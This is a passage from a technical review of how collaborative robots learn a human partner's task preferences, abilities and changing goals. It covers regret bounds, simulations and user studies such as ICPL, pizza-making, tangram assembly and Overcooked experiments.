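Here α is the share of the best total that the team aims for. Suppose the best pair would have earned 800 over 1,000 rounds. With α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, the target is 506, and a team that earned 450 has a regret of 56.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give efficient algorithms whose regret at this α grows no faster than T^(3/4), apart from logarithmic factors. The average shortfall per round therefore shrinks towards zero, but halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. The bound improves to √T if the partners agree beforehand on a code that translates sequences of human actions into assistant policies. The human can then use a few rounds to signal a new policy, so the assistant doesn't have to find it by trial and error. Halving the shortfall now takes only four times as many rounds, and no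 algorithm can improve on the √T rate except by logarithmic factors.

These are long-run guarantees. With four actions for each partner, the main term of the first bound is 16 · T^(3/4), before constants and logarithms. This falls below T, the largest possible loss over T rounds, only after about 65,000 rounds. The algorithms may do much better than their worst case, but the bound gives no useful guarantee for a task as short as an afternoon of cooking.

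The limit of 63% comes from the maximum coverage problem. Suppose the human's action is only a signal, there are k possible signals, and each assistant action satisfies some of the possible preferences. The best assistant policy uses the k actions that together satisfy the most preferences. Finding those actions is the maximum coverage problem, and guaranteeing more than 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of its best solution is NP-hard. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues extend the result to learning over many rounds, where beating the limit efficiently would require RP = NP, meaning that randomised algorithms could quickly solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check. The limit concerns how computing time grows with the size of the game, so a designer may still be able to solve a small game exactly.

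The guarantees don't cover preferences that depend on earlier rounds. If an adversary chose preferences this way, then in some games with four human actions and at least five preferences, any pair of learning algorithms would fall short of the best fixed pair by at least 0.3 per round, however long they played.

Each round is a separate task, so the assistant can't take a cup that the human would have wanted in the next round. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave open the case of a long task with one fixed preference, which is the case ICPL describes.

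## Results with simulated partners and with people

Studies of preference learning test whether the robot infers the right preference, whether the team does better, or whether the person has a better experience. These are separate claims. A robot could learn a person's preferences correctly and still be a poor partner, for instance if it learns them only as the job ends. It could also raise the team's reward without the person noticing or caring. The table shows which of these claims the main studies with human participants tested.

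| Study | Participants | When the robot learned | Claim tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 5 | During the task | Joint reward and experience |
| Candon and colleagues | 21 | Afterwards, from recordings | Inference |
| Munzer and colleagues | 1 | Between assemblies | Inference, judged by the number of corrections |
| Bhat and colleagues | 12 | During the task | Experience |
| *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* | 54 | During the task | Experience and team performance |
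| *Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation through Entropy-Based Monitoring and LLM Reasoning* | 14 | Never; people stated their preferences | Experience and speed |

### ICPL with simulated humans

Zhao and colleagues first tested their robots in the clearing task, using 100 random sets of individual rewards. For each set, a robot and a simulated human cleared the same three objects six times, and the robot kept its belief from one round to the next. The score was the team's reward in the sixth round, as a percentage of what a pair with full information could have earned.

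The simulations compared the Bayesian Learner and its information-seeking version with the lumped baseline and a pragmatic robot, which expected the person to teach it. The simulated humans were optimistic, expected-reward or pedagogic, and each type had a perfectly rational version and a noisy one with β = 1.

Each robot did best with the kind of human it assumed. The two Bayesian robots beat the pragmatic robot when the human was optimistic, and the pragmatic robot beat them when the human was pedagogic. Zhao and colleagues included the expected-reward human as a fairer test, because none of the robots assumed it. With the rational version of this human, both Bayesian robots reached the optimal reward and beat both baselines.

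That result is encouraging, but the expected-reward human isn't quite neutral. Like the optimistic human, it ignores the robot's beliefs, so it is closer to the Bayesian robots' assumptions than to the pragmatic robot's.

Seeking information made no significant difference in the clearing task. In the first round, the information-seeking robot sometimes stood still to see what the human would do, and it earned less than the plain Bayesian Learner. The two did about equally well in later rounds. The final score did not count the reward lost in the first round, which should have favoured the information-seeking robot if anything.

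The task itself may explain this. Two of the three objects need both partners to lift them, whatever the human prefers, and only the light object can go to either partner alone. Knowing the preference mainly helps the robot predict which object the human will reach for next, and the robot can learn most of what it needs by doing the task.

In Team Space Fortress, the simplified space battle, there is more to lose by acting first. Zhao and colleagues tested 20 random sets of rewards over three rounds. The information-seeking robot reliably beat the plain Bayesian Learner and the lumped baseline with every type of rational human. But it did no better than the pragmatic robot with optimistic and expected-reward humans, and worse with pedagogic ones. Waiting for information seems worthwhile when a hasty choice would exclude the human from a role they want more than the robot does.

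Zhao and colleagues also varied how reliable the optimistic human was, while the robots still assumed β = 1. Over 50 sets of rewards, the human's reliability had no effect on performance in the clearing task. After six rounds, the robot probably ranks the right candidate first even if it has given each choice too much or too little weight.

### A pilot with five people

Five people then played a similar clearing game on a screen, each controlling one of two robot arms by choosing objects. After two practice tasks, they played three rounds with each of the four robots. Every round began with one or two objects of each type, in the same arrangement. The table gives the average score in the last round.

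| Robot | Share of the optimal reward |
|---|---|
| Information-seeking Bayesian Learner | 86% |
| Bayesian Learner | 72% |
| Lumped reward | 62% |
| Pragmatic | 48% |

With so few people, Zhao and colleagues ran no statistical tests. The gap of 14 points between the two Bayesian robots is 70 points across five people, so a single bad game could account for it. The gap of 38 points between the first robot and the last is harder to explain that way. It suggests that these players acted more like people who expect help than like people who plan what to teach. The pragmatic robot was also at a disadvantage because its method was designed for people who see its action before choosing.

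The participants also rated how fluently the team worked, how much its fluency improved, how much they liked the robot as a partner and how well it had learned their reward. Both Bayesian robots got higher fluency ratings than the baselines. The information-seeking robot got the highest average ratings as a partner and as a learner, even though it had spent some early moves gathering information. People may not mind a slow start if they can see the robot improve.

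This pilot is the only test of ICPL with people, and it measures joint reward more directly than it measures contribution preferences. Calculating the team's score as a percentage of the optimum requires a known value for each of the person's actions. The score therefore shows how well the team did on a predefined reward. Testing whether the robot could discover that someone dislikes handling glass would require a different study.

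### Learning pizza preferences from actions and buttons

Candon and colleagues tested whether a robot learns more from a person's actions and button presses together than from either alone. In their simulation, 100 partners with random preferences each made 10 pizzas with the robot. The main measure was the distance between the eight true preference weights and the robot's average guess, where 0 is a perfect match.

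The average error was 0.15 with both kinds of feedback, 0.25 with buttons alone and 0.24 with actions alone. Combining the two was significantly better than using either alone. The averages cover three levels of rationality, with β set to 0.1, 1 or 10 for the person's actions and for the robot's assumptions about both kinds of feedback.

Buttons and actions gave nearly the same average error, but which was better depended on β. The simulated partner pressed a button after every robot action and never pressed the wrong one, whatever the value of β. At β = 0.1 the robot treated these perfect judgements as almost random, and its error from buttons alone was 0.44, the worst result of all. The published averages imply an error at the two higher levels of about 0.16 for buttons and 0.23 for actions, so buttons were the better source when the robot treated them as reliable. With both kinds of feedback,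 the error fell to 0.08 at β = 1 and 0.09 at β = 10.

Candon and colleagues then gave the robot a wrong value of β for the person's actions. This significantly increased the error, especially when the person was erratic (β = 1) and the robot assumed they were careful (β = 10). The one-feature cheese example shows how this can happen. Someone with a weight of 1 and a β of 1 puts the cheese on first 73% of the time. A robot that assumes β = 10 would predict almost 100% for that weight, and can match the 73% only by lowering the weight to 0.1. A wrong β for the buttons mattered less, raising the average error from 0.10 to 0.12.

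An error in the size of a weight doesn't always change what the robot does. With a weight of 0.1, it would still pass the cheese first if nothing else differed. Candon and colleagues therefore also measured conflicts, the share of actions that would differ from the best ones if the robot followed what it had learned.

They next recruited 21 people, 16 of them students, to make pizzas with a real robot arm. A small second robot on the table talked to the participants and occasionally reminded them to use the buttons. After a practice pizza, each person chose a preference from a list, and the experimenter checked that they understood it. Each person then made three pizzas. The researchers used the practice pizza to set a separate β for each person's actions and button presses.

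| Feedback used | Weight error | Conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Actions and buttons | **0.849** | 36.4% |
| Actions only | 0.911 | **33.3%** |
| Buttons only | 1.005 | 46.6% |

The overall effect of feedback type on the weight error was not significant at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.07). Buttons alone were significantly worse than the average of all three conditions (p = 0.037), but Candon and colleagues didn't compare the conditions in pairs. On conflicts, actions alone did about 3 percentage points better than the combination. That gap is only half the size of the standard errors, so the study doesn't show whether the buttons added anything useful.

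The clearer finding is that people's ordinary actions carried at least as much information as their deliberate feedback. In the simulation, feedback carried more information at sensible values of β. The results probably differ because real people don't judge every robot action, or judge each one perfectly. The finding supports the basic idea of learning from a partner's actions during the task, at least for preferences that apply to both partners.

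The errors were also about ten times as large as the lowest errors in the simulation. Some of the difference may come from making three pizzas instead of ten, and some from people not behaving like the model. Even with the best estimate, the robot would have chosen the wrong action a third of the time. Candon and colleagues ran the learning afterwards on recordings, so nobody worked with a robot that had adapted to them. The study therefore tests how well preferences can be inferred, but not whether better inference would have made better teams.

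### Robots that adapted to their partners

Robots had adapted to people in earlier studies, but they learned from different evidence or learned different preferences. In Munzer and colleagues' 2017 experiment, one user assembled a toolbox four times with a two-armed Baxter robot. The user wanted an uncluttered workspace and a fixed order for the six attachments. When the robot proposed something that went against these preferences, the user corrected it, and the robot relearned the preferences after each assembly.

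The first assembly took 19 corrections and the fourth took 5, although one panel started in a different place the fourth time. To decide when to check with the user, the robot trained 25 models on random three-quarter samples of its data and asked when its estimate of the possible error was too high. It needed to check less with each assembly. This was a demonstration with one user and no comparison robot. The robot also learned from explicit corrections, which take the person's attention.

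In their simulations, the robot still learned when the simulated user let 40% of its mistakes pass. But after about five tasks, this user was giving more corrections than a user who corrected every mistake, so staying silent saved no effort. The learned preference also carried over when a new block was added to a stacking task. The robot returned to its best performance within about 10 repetitions, faster than if it had started learning from scratch.

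In Bhat and colleagues' search missions, people trusted the robot most when it adopted their weights for health and time. On a nine-question trust scale, it scored higher than both the robot that learned nothing (p = 0.001) and the one that learned their weights but kept its own (p = 0.014). The second comparison is more useful because both robots had learned the weights, so it tests the effect of acting on them.

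Participants agreed more with the adaptive robot, which is less surprising because it tends to recommend what they already want to do. Bhat and colleagues mention improved performance in their conclusion, but the results they report are for trust and agreement.

*Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* measured trust and performance in two experiments with 54 people in total. When the robot's starting belief came from earlier participants' data, adapting to the individual did not appear to improve trust or performance. When the starting belief was uniform, adapting raised people's trust and their opinion of the team's performance, but objective performance stayed the same.

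A good guess about the average person's preferences therefore removed most of the benefit of learning each person's. Neither ICPL nor PIE has been tested against this demanding baseline. Zhao and colleagues' robots start without such a guess, so the pilot can't show how they would compare with a robot that was simply given most people's preferences.

*Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) reports the same pattern in its user study. Adapting improved trust and perceived performance when the robot lacked a good starting belief. Its simulations also suggest that alignment matters for trust mainly when the task is risky. If so, a kitchen robot that misjudges who should carry the spoons might lose less trust than one that makes the same mistake with glasses, which can break.

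The largest experiment on early exploration concerns learning people's abilities. Liu, Natarajan and Gombolay (2021) divided 90 people among robot schedulers that put different amounts of effort into learning how good their teammates were at each task. The more a robot explored, the better people performed (p = 0.004) and the stronger they felt their working relationship was (p < 0.001). This experiment gives better evidence than the ICPL pilot that early exploration can be worthwhile with real people. But a robot can measure someone's ability by timing them, whereas it has to infer their preferences from their choices.

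### Preferences, speed and standing idle

ICPL adds a person's preference to the task reward, which assumes that people would accept a somewhat slower team in return for work they like. Gombolay, Huang and Shah (2015), in *Coordination of Human-Robot Teaming with Human Task Preferences*, tested how much people care about doing the work they prefer. Seventeen participants built a Lego model with a robot and a human assistant. The robot and the humans could all fetch kits of parts, but only the humans could assemble them. The robot asked participants which job they preferred, and most chose building.

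Each participant then worked under three schedules of roughly equal length. One gave them at most one task of the kind they disliked, one ignored their preference, and one gave them at most one task of the kind they liked. They didn't know that the schedules differed in this way.

At the end, participants said they would rather work again with a robot that followed their preferences than with one that didn't know them (p < 0.001). They also preferred the uninformed robot to one that scheduled against their preferences (p = 0.001). The questions described each kind of robot, such as one that assigned the tasks they preferred, so participants were unlikely to say that getting those tasks made the robot less appealing.

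The ratings taken straight after each schedule were less clear. Participants felt more liked by the robot when it ignored their preference than when it opposed it. But they felt more strongly that the robot didn't understand what they were trying to do when it followed their preference than when it opposed it. Each result had a p-value of 0.048. With 21 questionnaire items and three pairs of schedules, about three of the 63 possible comparisons would fall below 0.05 by chance.

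A plausible reason for the second result is that the human assistant was usually faster at building, so an efficient team would leave the building to the assistant and have the participant fetch. When participants were given the work they liked, they were also given less of it to do.

| Schedule | Average work for the participant |
|---|---|
| Followed the preference | 373 seconds |
| Ignored the preference | 345 seconds |
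| Opposed the preference | 448 seconds |

Gombolay and colleagues concluded that a robot has to balance giving people the tasks they prefer against their wish to be useful. To separate the two, *Computational design of mixed-initiative human–robot teaming that considers human factors* (Gombolay, Bair and colleagues, 2017) varied task preference and workload independently. Participants got either only preferred tasks or only non-preferred ones, with either a typical workload or about half of one. The robot kept the total time roughly equal across all four schedules.

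The researchers concluded from these experiments that people will usually give up their preferred tasks if this helps the team work together better. Giving someone more of the work they like can make the teamwork worse if they then spend more time idle. People's impressions of how fast the team worked depended on their preferences and workload, even though the schedules took the same time.

ICPL can represent a person's preference for working over waiting, because it treats doing nothing as an action with its own value. Suppose a person gets 6 points for building, 4 for fetching and 1 for waiting (invented numbers). Over four steps, two builds and two waits are worth 14 points, while four fetches are worth 16. A robot that counted only preferred tasks would choose the first plan, but one that had learned all three values would choose the second. The robot would have to see the person choose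 between fetching and waiting to learn that preference, so a robot that asks only about favourite tasks could miss it.

In *Encouraging Human Interaction with Robot Teams* (2022), users preferred robot teams that divided the work in a way that was easy to understand, even if this might be inefficient. They also preferred teams that gave them a fair share. But in one example the fair team left the user the nearest ball to collect instead of the farthest, and in another it left them one ball instead of two. Users may have preferred these teams because they were fair, or only because they had to walk less.

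*Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation through Entropy-Based Monitoring and LLM Reasoning* more recently tested preference against speed. Fourteen people assembled two figures from 14 tangram pieces. In one condition, they could place any piece and tell the robot what they wanted. A language model turned each request into costs for the robot: 0.01 for a piece the person wanted it to place, 100 for one they wanted to place themselves, and 1 for the rest. The robot then took the available piece with the lowest cost, after allowing for its distance from the person's hand. In the other condition, the system assigned a piece to each partner at every turn.

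With free choice, teams finished sooner and people spent less time idle (both p < 0.001). People also found the robot more predictable and the work less frustrating (both p < 0.01), but mental demand did not differ significantly. Twelve of the 14 participants preferred free choice, one preferred assigned roles and one had no preference. No two people chose the same pieces in the same order, so a fixed division of the work would have suited few of them.

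This is good evidence that people like choosing their own part of a job, but the robot didn't have to infer anything. People told it what they wanted, and an experimenter identified their actions by hand. The time saved may also have had little to do with preferences. Under assigned roles, each partner placed seven pieces and the robot set the pace. People who chose freely placed an average of 8.7, leaving the robot 5.3, or 24% fewer than before. A robot that let people work at their own speed might have saved much of the same time.

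The result seems to conflict with an earlier finding that Gombolay and colleagues describe, in which people preferred to leave the scheduling to a robot when it produced more efficient schedules. But both findings are consistent with people favouring whichever arrangement keeps the work moving, since free choice was also the faster option in the tangram task. However, Gombolay and colleagues found in 2017 that people knew less about what their teammates were doing when they left the scheduling to the robot. The one tangram participant who preferred assigned roles didn't understand the robot's reasons, but trusted that it had a strategy.

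## When actions do not reveal a fixed preference

A robot that learns from someone's choices can misjudge that person's preferences even if it sees every action and calculates correctly. The robots that Zhao and colleagues tested assume that a partner has one fixed preference and that it is among the candidates they already consider. But people may still be finding out what they like, change their minds, want something the robot hasn't considered, or avoid a job because they can't do it. Even if someone fits all the assumptions, several rewards may explain their actions.

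### Several rewards explain the same actions

Suppose a rack holds plates, bowls and glasses, and a person always takes the glasses first, then the bowls, then the plates. The robot can learn this order, but not whether the person likes bowls almost as much as glasses or barely more than plates. This matters if the robot also handles bowls well and the team has to decide who gets them. If the person never makes mistakes, watching the same routine again won't show the robot how strong each preference is.

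*Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022) studied how a robot can learn more by changing the choices a person faces. The partners share a reward that only the person knows. At the start of each episode, the robot commits to a policy, the person sees it and responds with their own, and the robot observes that response. The robot's policy partly determines what each of the person's actions leads to, so choosing a policy amounts to designing an environment for the person.

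In the rack example, let a plate be worth 0, a glass 1, and a bowl an unknown value u in between. Suppose the robot could arrange for reaching left to always get a bowl, and for reaching right to get a glass with probability p and a plate otherwise. A person who maximises their average reward reaches left whenever u is greater than p. If they reach left at p = 0.5, u is at least 0.5, and offering the same choice again gives the robot no new information. If they then reach right at p = 0.75, u is between 0.5 and 0.75. If the robot keeps setting p to the middle of the remaining range, each further choice halves that range.

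Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that the robot can't learn the scale or zero point of the rewards from the person's best responses, but neither affects the best joint plan in their game. They also prove that the person's response to a single, well-chosen robot policy can in principle determine everything else about the rewards, if the person always responds optimally and the robot's policies can produce any transition probabilities.

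The robot can't construct this policy without already knowing the reward, because the policy in the proof makes the person exactly indifferent between two actions in every state but one, like setting p equal to u. The result is more useful for checking a guess about the reward. The robot can build the policy that would be ideal if the guess were true and test the guess in a single episode, but even this check depends on the person breaking ties in a convenient way.

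Kleine Büning and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption about transitions is very strong. A kitchen robot can take items away or block a drawer, but it can't make a reach to the right produce a glass three times out of four. They also note that a robot usually doesn't need the exact reward to be a good partner. Their practical algorithm picks any reward that fits all the person's responses so far, acts as if it were true, and uses the next response to rule out more candidates. Its average loss per episode shrinks to zero if, for every wrong reward that would lead to a bad joint plan, at least one of the person's best responses to that plan would look like a mistake under that reward.

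In one simulated task, a person steered a cart through a seven-by-seven maze towards three rewards whose locations the robot didn't know, while the robot unlocked two of the four doors at each step. After a few episodes, the robot lost much less reward than a standard IRL learner that had seen the person respond to only one policy. When the simulated person sometimes made mistakes, the robot also learned more from seeing behaviour in new mazes than from seeing extra behaviour in the old one.

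An ICPL robot has less control than this, and it doesn't announce its policy. But it already knows its own reward, so a partner who acts for the good of the team can reveal the scale of their preference too. In the plate-and-glass example, a person who takes the glass sets a lower limit on their gain, and a person who leaves it to a robot that would gain 4 points sets an upper limit of 4.

### The person is still finding out what they like

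Someone who has just started working with a robot may not know yet whether they would rather carry glasses or plates. They try both, and a robot that assumes they have a settled preference will treat each choice as evidence of what they want.

Chan and colleagues tested this in the assistive multi-armed bandit, using simulated people who had four options and 50 rounds. Each option gave a reward of either 1 or 0, with fixed probabilities that nobody knew at the start. In each round, the person requested an option, the robot decided which option to carry out, and only the person saw the result.

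A robot can easily help a person who already knows the best option by carrying out whatever they have requested most often. If they request the best option more often than any other, the total expected loss stays finite however long the game lasts.

The same robot can fail badly with a person who is still learning their own preferences. Suppose handling a plate is always worth 0.5 to someone, while handling a glass is worth 1 on 70% of occasions and 0 on the rest, for an average of 0.7. If their first glass is worth 0, their observed average for glasses is 0, so they start requesting plates. The robot sees mostly requests for plates and settles on plates. Neither partner tries the glasses again, and they average 0.2 less per round than they would with glasses. Chan and colleagues prove that such a pair can get stuck permanently.

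They also describe a fix in which the robot gives the person each option from time to time, but less and less often, and otherwise follows the person's most common request. If the person requests whatever has gone best so far more often than anything else, the share of rounds spent on worse options falls to zero. An ICPL robot can't override its partner, but it could sometimes take the plates itself and leave the glasses to its partner.

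The table shows how much a trained robot changed the person's total reward over the 50 rounds, compared with no help.

| How the person learns | Robot knows how they learn | Robot assumes a settled preference | Robot assumes the first strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the best option so far, with occasional random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 | +2.13 |
| Repeats an option after a success, switches after a failure | +3.75 | −1.97 | +0.94 |
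| Picks each option as often as it seems likely to be the best | +0.60 | −0.19 | +0.33 |
| Favours options that are promising or little tried, with some noise | +2.43 | +1.28 | +1.76 |
| Learns almost optimally | −0.71 | −1.50 | −1.09 |

A robot that assumed a settled preference was worse than no help for four of the five learners, probably because it overrode people's experiments and so deprived them of the experience they needed. After five choices, its estimate of the payoffs was also worse than its starting belief for three of the five learners.

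People who repeat a success and switch after a failure gained the most from the robot's help. This is a poor way to learn alone, but the robot can infer from each request whether the previous round succeeded, and so work out the best option itself. With its help, these people fell 3.5 points short of what they would have scored by always choosing the best option, close to the 3.2-point shortfall of the best unassisted learner.

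The robot in the last column seems a reasonable default, since it helped everyone except the near-optimal learner, who had little to gain. But these people were all simulated, and Chan and colleagues leave open how well the results apply to real people.

### The person changes their mind

After a person takes three glasses, the Bayesian Learner's belief that they prefer the glass is 0.92. If the person then switches to preferring plates, they have to take three plates to bring the belief back to 0.50, and the job may be over by then. The update multiplies the likelihoods of all the actions, so old evidence counts as much as new.

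One repair is to assume before every action that the person may have switched. With a 10% chance of a switch between two candidates, the belief drops from 0.92 to 0.83 before the first plate, and two plates bring it down to 0.46. Recursive Bayesian, a method by Jain and Argall, works this way. But it doesn't track which earlier actions still matter. For example, someone who gives up on a smoothie and makes a parfait can still use the fruit they have chopped.

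*I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that tries to detect when a person changes their mind about what to make. The robot has a list of recipes and many ways to make each one. It keeps up to three subsets of the person's past actions that might still be relevant, and adds each new action to all of them. If at least one subset fits a recipe, the robot assumes that nothing has changed. If none fits, it infers that the person has changed their mind.

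The robot then works out which earlier actions could belong to the new recipe. It discards the most specialised ones first, because an action that appears in many recipes is more likely to still be useful. It keeps subsets of the earlier actions that, combined with the latest action, fit a single recipe. Like the cooking robot described earlier, it also looks ahead and favours actions that would help with many of the remaining recipes.

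Ghose and colleagues simulated 870 pairs of first and second recipes, with an average of 28.7 steps when the person made no mistakes. The robot guessed the recipe from a set of actions using a classifier that was right 86.8% of the time on test data. One simulated person never switched recipes, one switched once, and one switched once and made a mistake on 10% of steps. With both people who switched, the robot settled on the right recipe sooner than the Recursive Bayesian method did. With the person who didn't, both methods settled around the middle of the task.

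In a single demonstration on a physical robot, one of the researchers began a berry smoothie and switched to a fruit parfait. The robot detected the change when the researcher put yogurt in a glass instead of the blender, and it fetched oatmeal and added fruit. The recursive Bayesian method didn't detect the change until the last step.

This is a promising way to handle changing goals, but it would be harder to use for contribution preferences. One spoonful of yogurt in the wrong container can reveal a switch because a recipe rules some actions out, whereas a preference only makes some actions less likely. Someone who still prefers glasses may take a plate because the robot is in the way. The robot may therefore never see an outright contradiction, and would have to decide how many unlikely actions to accept before concluding that the person had changed their mind.

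### The preference is not on the robot's list

The robot's belief always adds up to 1 across the candidate preferences, even if all of them are wrong. Suppose a person takes whatever is nearest, but the robot considers only "wants glasses" and "wants plates". If the glasses happen to be at the front, five glasses in a row raise the Bayesian Learner's belief in "wants glasses" from 0.50 to 0.98, even though the person has no such preference. When the next load has the plates at the front, the robot will wrongly predict that the person will take a glass.

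More feedback can therefore make the robot perform worse. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), 500 simulated people each gave a robot one demonstration and then 10 preferences. When a robot using this kind of Bayesian learning had a model with only two of the three features that mattered, its performance fell as the preferences came in, because it treated them as feedback about those two features. When its model included all three, it did at least as well as the paper's own method, which the paper recommends for cases where features are missing.

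Another solution is to let the robot add goals to its list during the task. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* does this with a method called BALI. A language model proposes goals that fit what the person has said and done, and scores each one. As the person continues, the model adds new goals and drops those that no longer fit. Another model scores how much each possible robot action would help with each goal.

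The table compares BALI with robots that used less information. None of them had a list of recipes, and the meals took an average of 22.7 steps.

| Robot | Extra steps | Best guess correct | Right meal in top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the person's actions only | 11.75 | 50% | 87% |
| Uses dialogue only | 13.44 | 57% | 90% |
| BALI without questions | 4.90 | 58% | 98% |
| BALI with questions and a larger model | 3.12 | 79% | 99% |

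Actions and language worked much better together than either did alone, but a complete list of recipes still helped a lot. A robot that used only actions took 2.12 extra steps with a list of all 30 recipes and 11.75 without it, although the two versions also planned differently. When BALI had the list and many ways to cook each recipe, it took 0.12 extra steps without questions and none with them.

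The simulated people always made one of those 30 fairly ordinary recipes, which a language model could easily think of. The study didn't test unusual preferences about sharing the work, such as wanting whatever is nearest, which might be harder to guess. It also assumed that the person's goal stayed fixed. The only tests with real people were three demonstrations with members of the research group, in which the robot took 12 to 14 seconds to decide on each step.

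### The person avoids the box because they cannot lift it

Someone who always leaves the heavy box may dislike carrying it or be unable to lift it. Zhao and colleagues say that preferences can reflect differences in capability, so their human reward may cover both dislike and inability. But the robot should respond differently to each.

Suppose a box and a glass are left. In this invented example, the robot gets 1 point for the box and 5 for the glass, and the person gets 2 for the box and 4 for the glass. Their combined reward is 7 if the person takes the box and 5 if the robot does. The best plan therefore leaves the box to the person, even though they would rather have the glass. If they can't lift the box, however, the robot should take it, because otherwise it will stay where it is. A robot that interprets every dislike as an inability will keep doing a job that its partner could do,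 which lowers the combined reward by 2 points each time.

The usual ICPL robot can't distinguish between a person who is unable to move a box and one who dislikes moving it, because it assumes it already knows what every action can achieve. A very large negative reward for moving the box would at least stop the robot from relying on the person, but in the clearing task every candidate reward is between 1 and 10. Treating inability as a reward also makes it harder to reuse what the robot learns. Someone who can't lift a box of books probably can't lift a box of pans, but someone who dislikes moving books may not mind moving pans.

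*Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues, 2026) makes the opposite assumption to ICPL, because its robot knows the reward and has to learn the person's abilities. Each ability is either present or absent, and an action that requires a missing ability changes nothing. After each shared task, the robot samples 500 possible sets of abilities for the person and plans how the team would do the task with each one. It keeps the sets whose plans are close to what the team actually did, and assumes that the person has an ability if more than half of these sets include it.

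In a simulated household with 20 abilities, the robot's error fell almost to zero within five tasks. At first, its partner had to correct about 75% of its actions. By the end, a fairly capable partner had to correct less than 30%, and a partner who could handle objects in only two rooms had to correct less than 5%.

Results were weaker in Overcooked, a cooking game where several plans are often equally good. The robot assigned its simulated partners fewer impossible actions, but two of the three types of partner corrected it about as often as before. Knowing what partners could do wasn't enough to predict which workable plan they would choose.

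Tisnikar and colleagues then recorded 15 people playing 225 games of Overcooked with some of their actions disabled. People rarely followed the plan the robot expected, so the robot rejected almost every set of abilities it tried. An improved version compared each game with up to 50 plans for each set of abilities. The table shows the share of the ten abilities that each version got wrong.

| Disabled actions | One plan per set | Many plans per set |
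|---|---|---|
| Handling vegetables | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Cutting and delivering | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| Handling plates and delivering | 0.46 | 0.27 |

The improvement is large, but so is the remaining error. People who couldn't handle vegetables lacked three of the ten listed abilities, as did people who couldn't handle plates or deliver. A robot that assumed they could do everything would have had an error of 0.30 in both cases, and the improved version barely did better than that. The results show that a robot has to allow for people's different ways of working, but not yet that it can learn their abilities well by watching them.

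A helpful teammate can make an inability even harder to see. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this with robots only in *Watch, Infer, Coordinate*. A helper robot watches a robot with a hidden physical limit carry an object with a partner, then takes the partner's place on a new task. The partner may compensate for the limit, so the object still moves as intended. Ye and colleagues therefore score each possible limit by how well it explains both robots' actions. In three simulated carrying tasks, with between 172 and 2,665 possible limits, their helper did almost as well as one that knew the true limit.

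Tisnikar and colleagues leave the problem of learning abilities and preferences at the same time to future work. If a robot knows neither, and its partner always has something better to do than lift the box, it can't tell whether they are unable to lift it or just prefer not to. It needs a situation where a reluctant but able partner would lift the box. The earlier example is such a situation, because someone who only mildly dislikes the box should take it for the good of the team. If they leave it, they probably either can't lift it or dislike it much more than the robot thought. A robot that always takes the box first will never see what its partner would do. Asking "Can you lift this?" may be easier for both of them.
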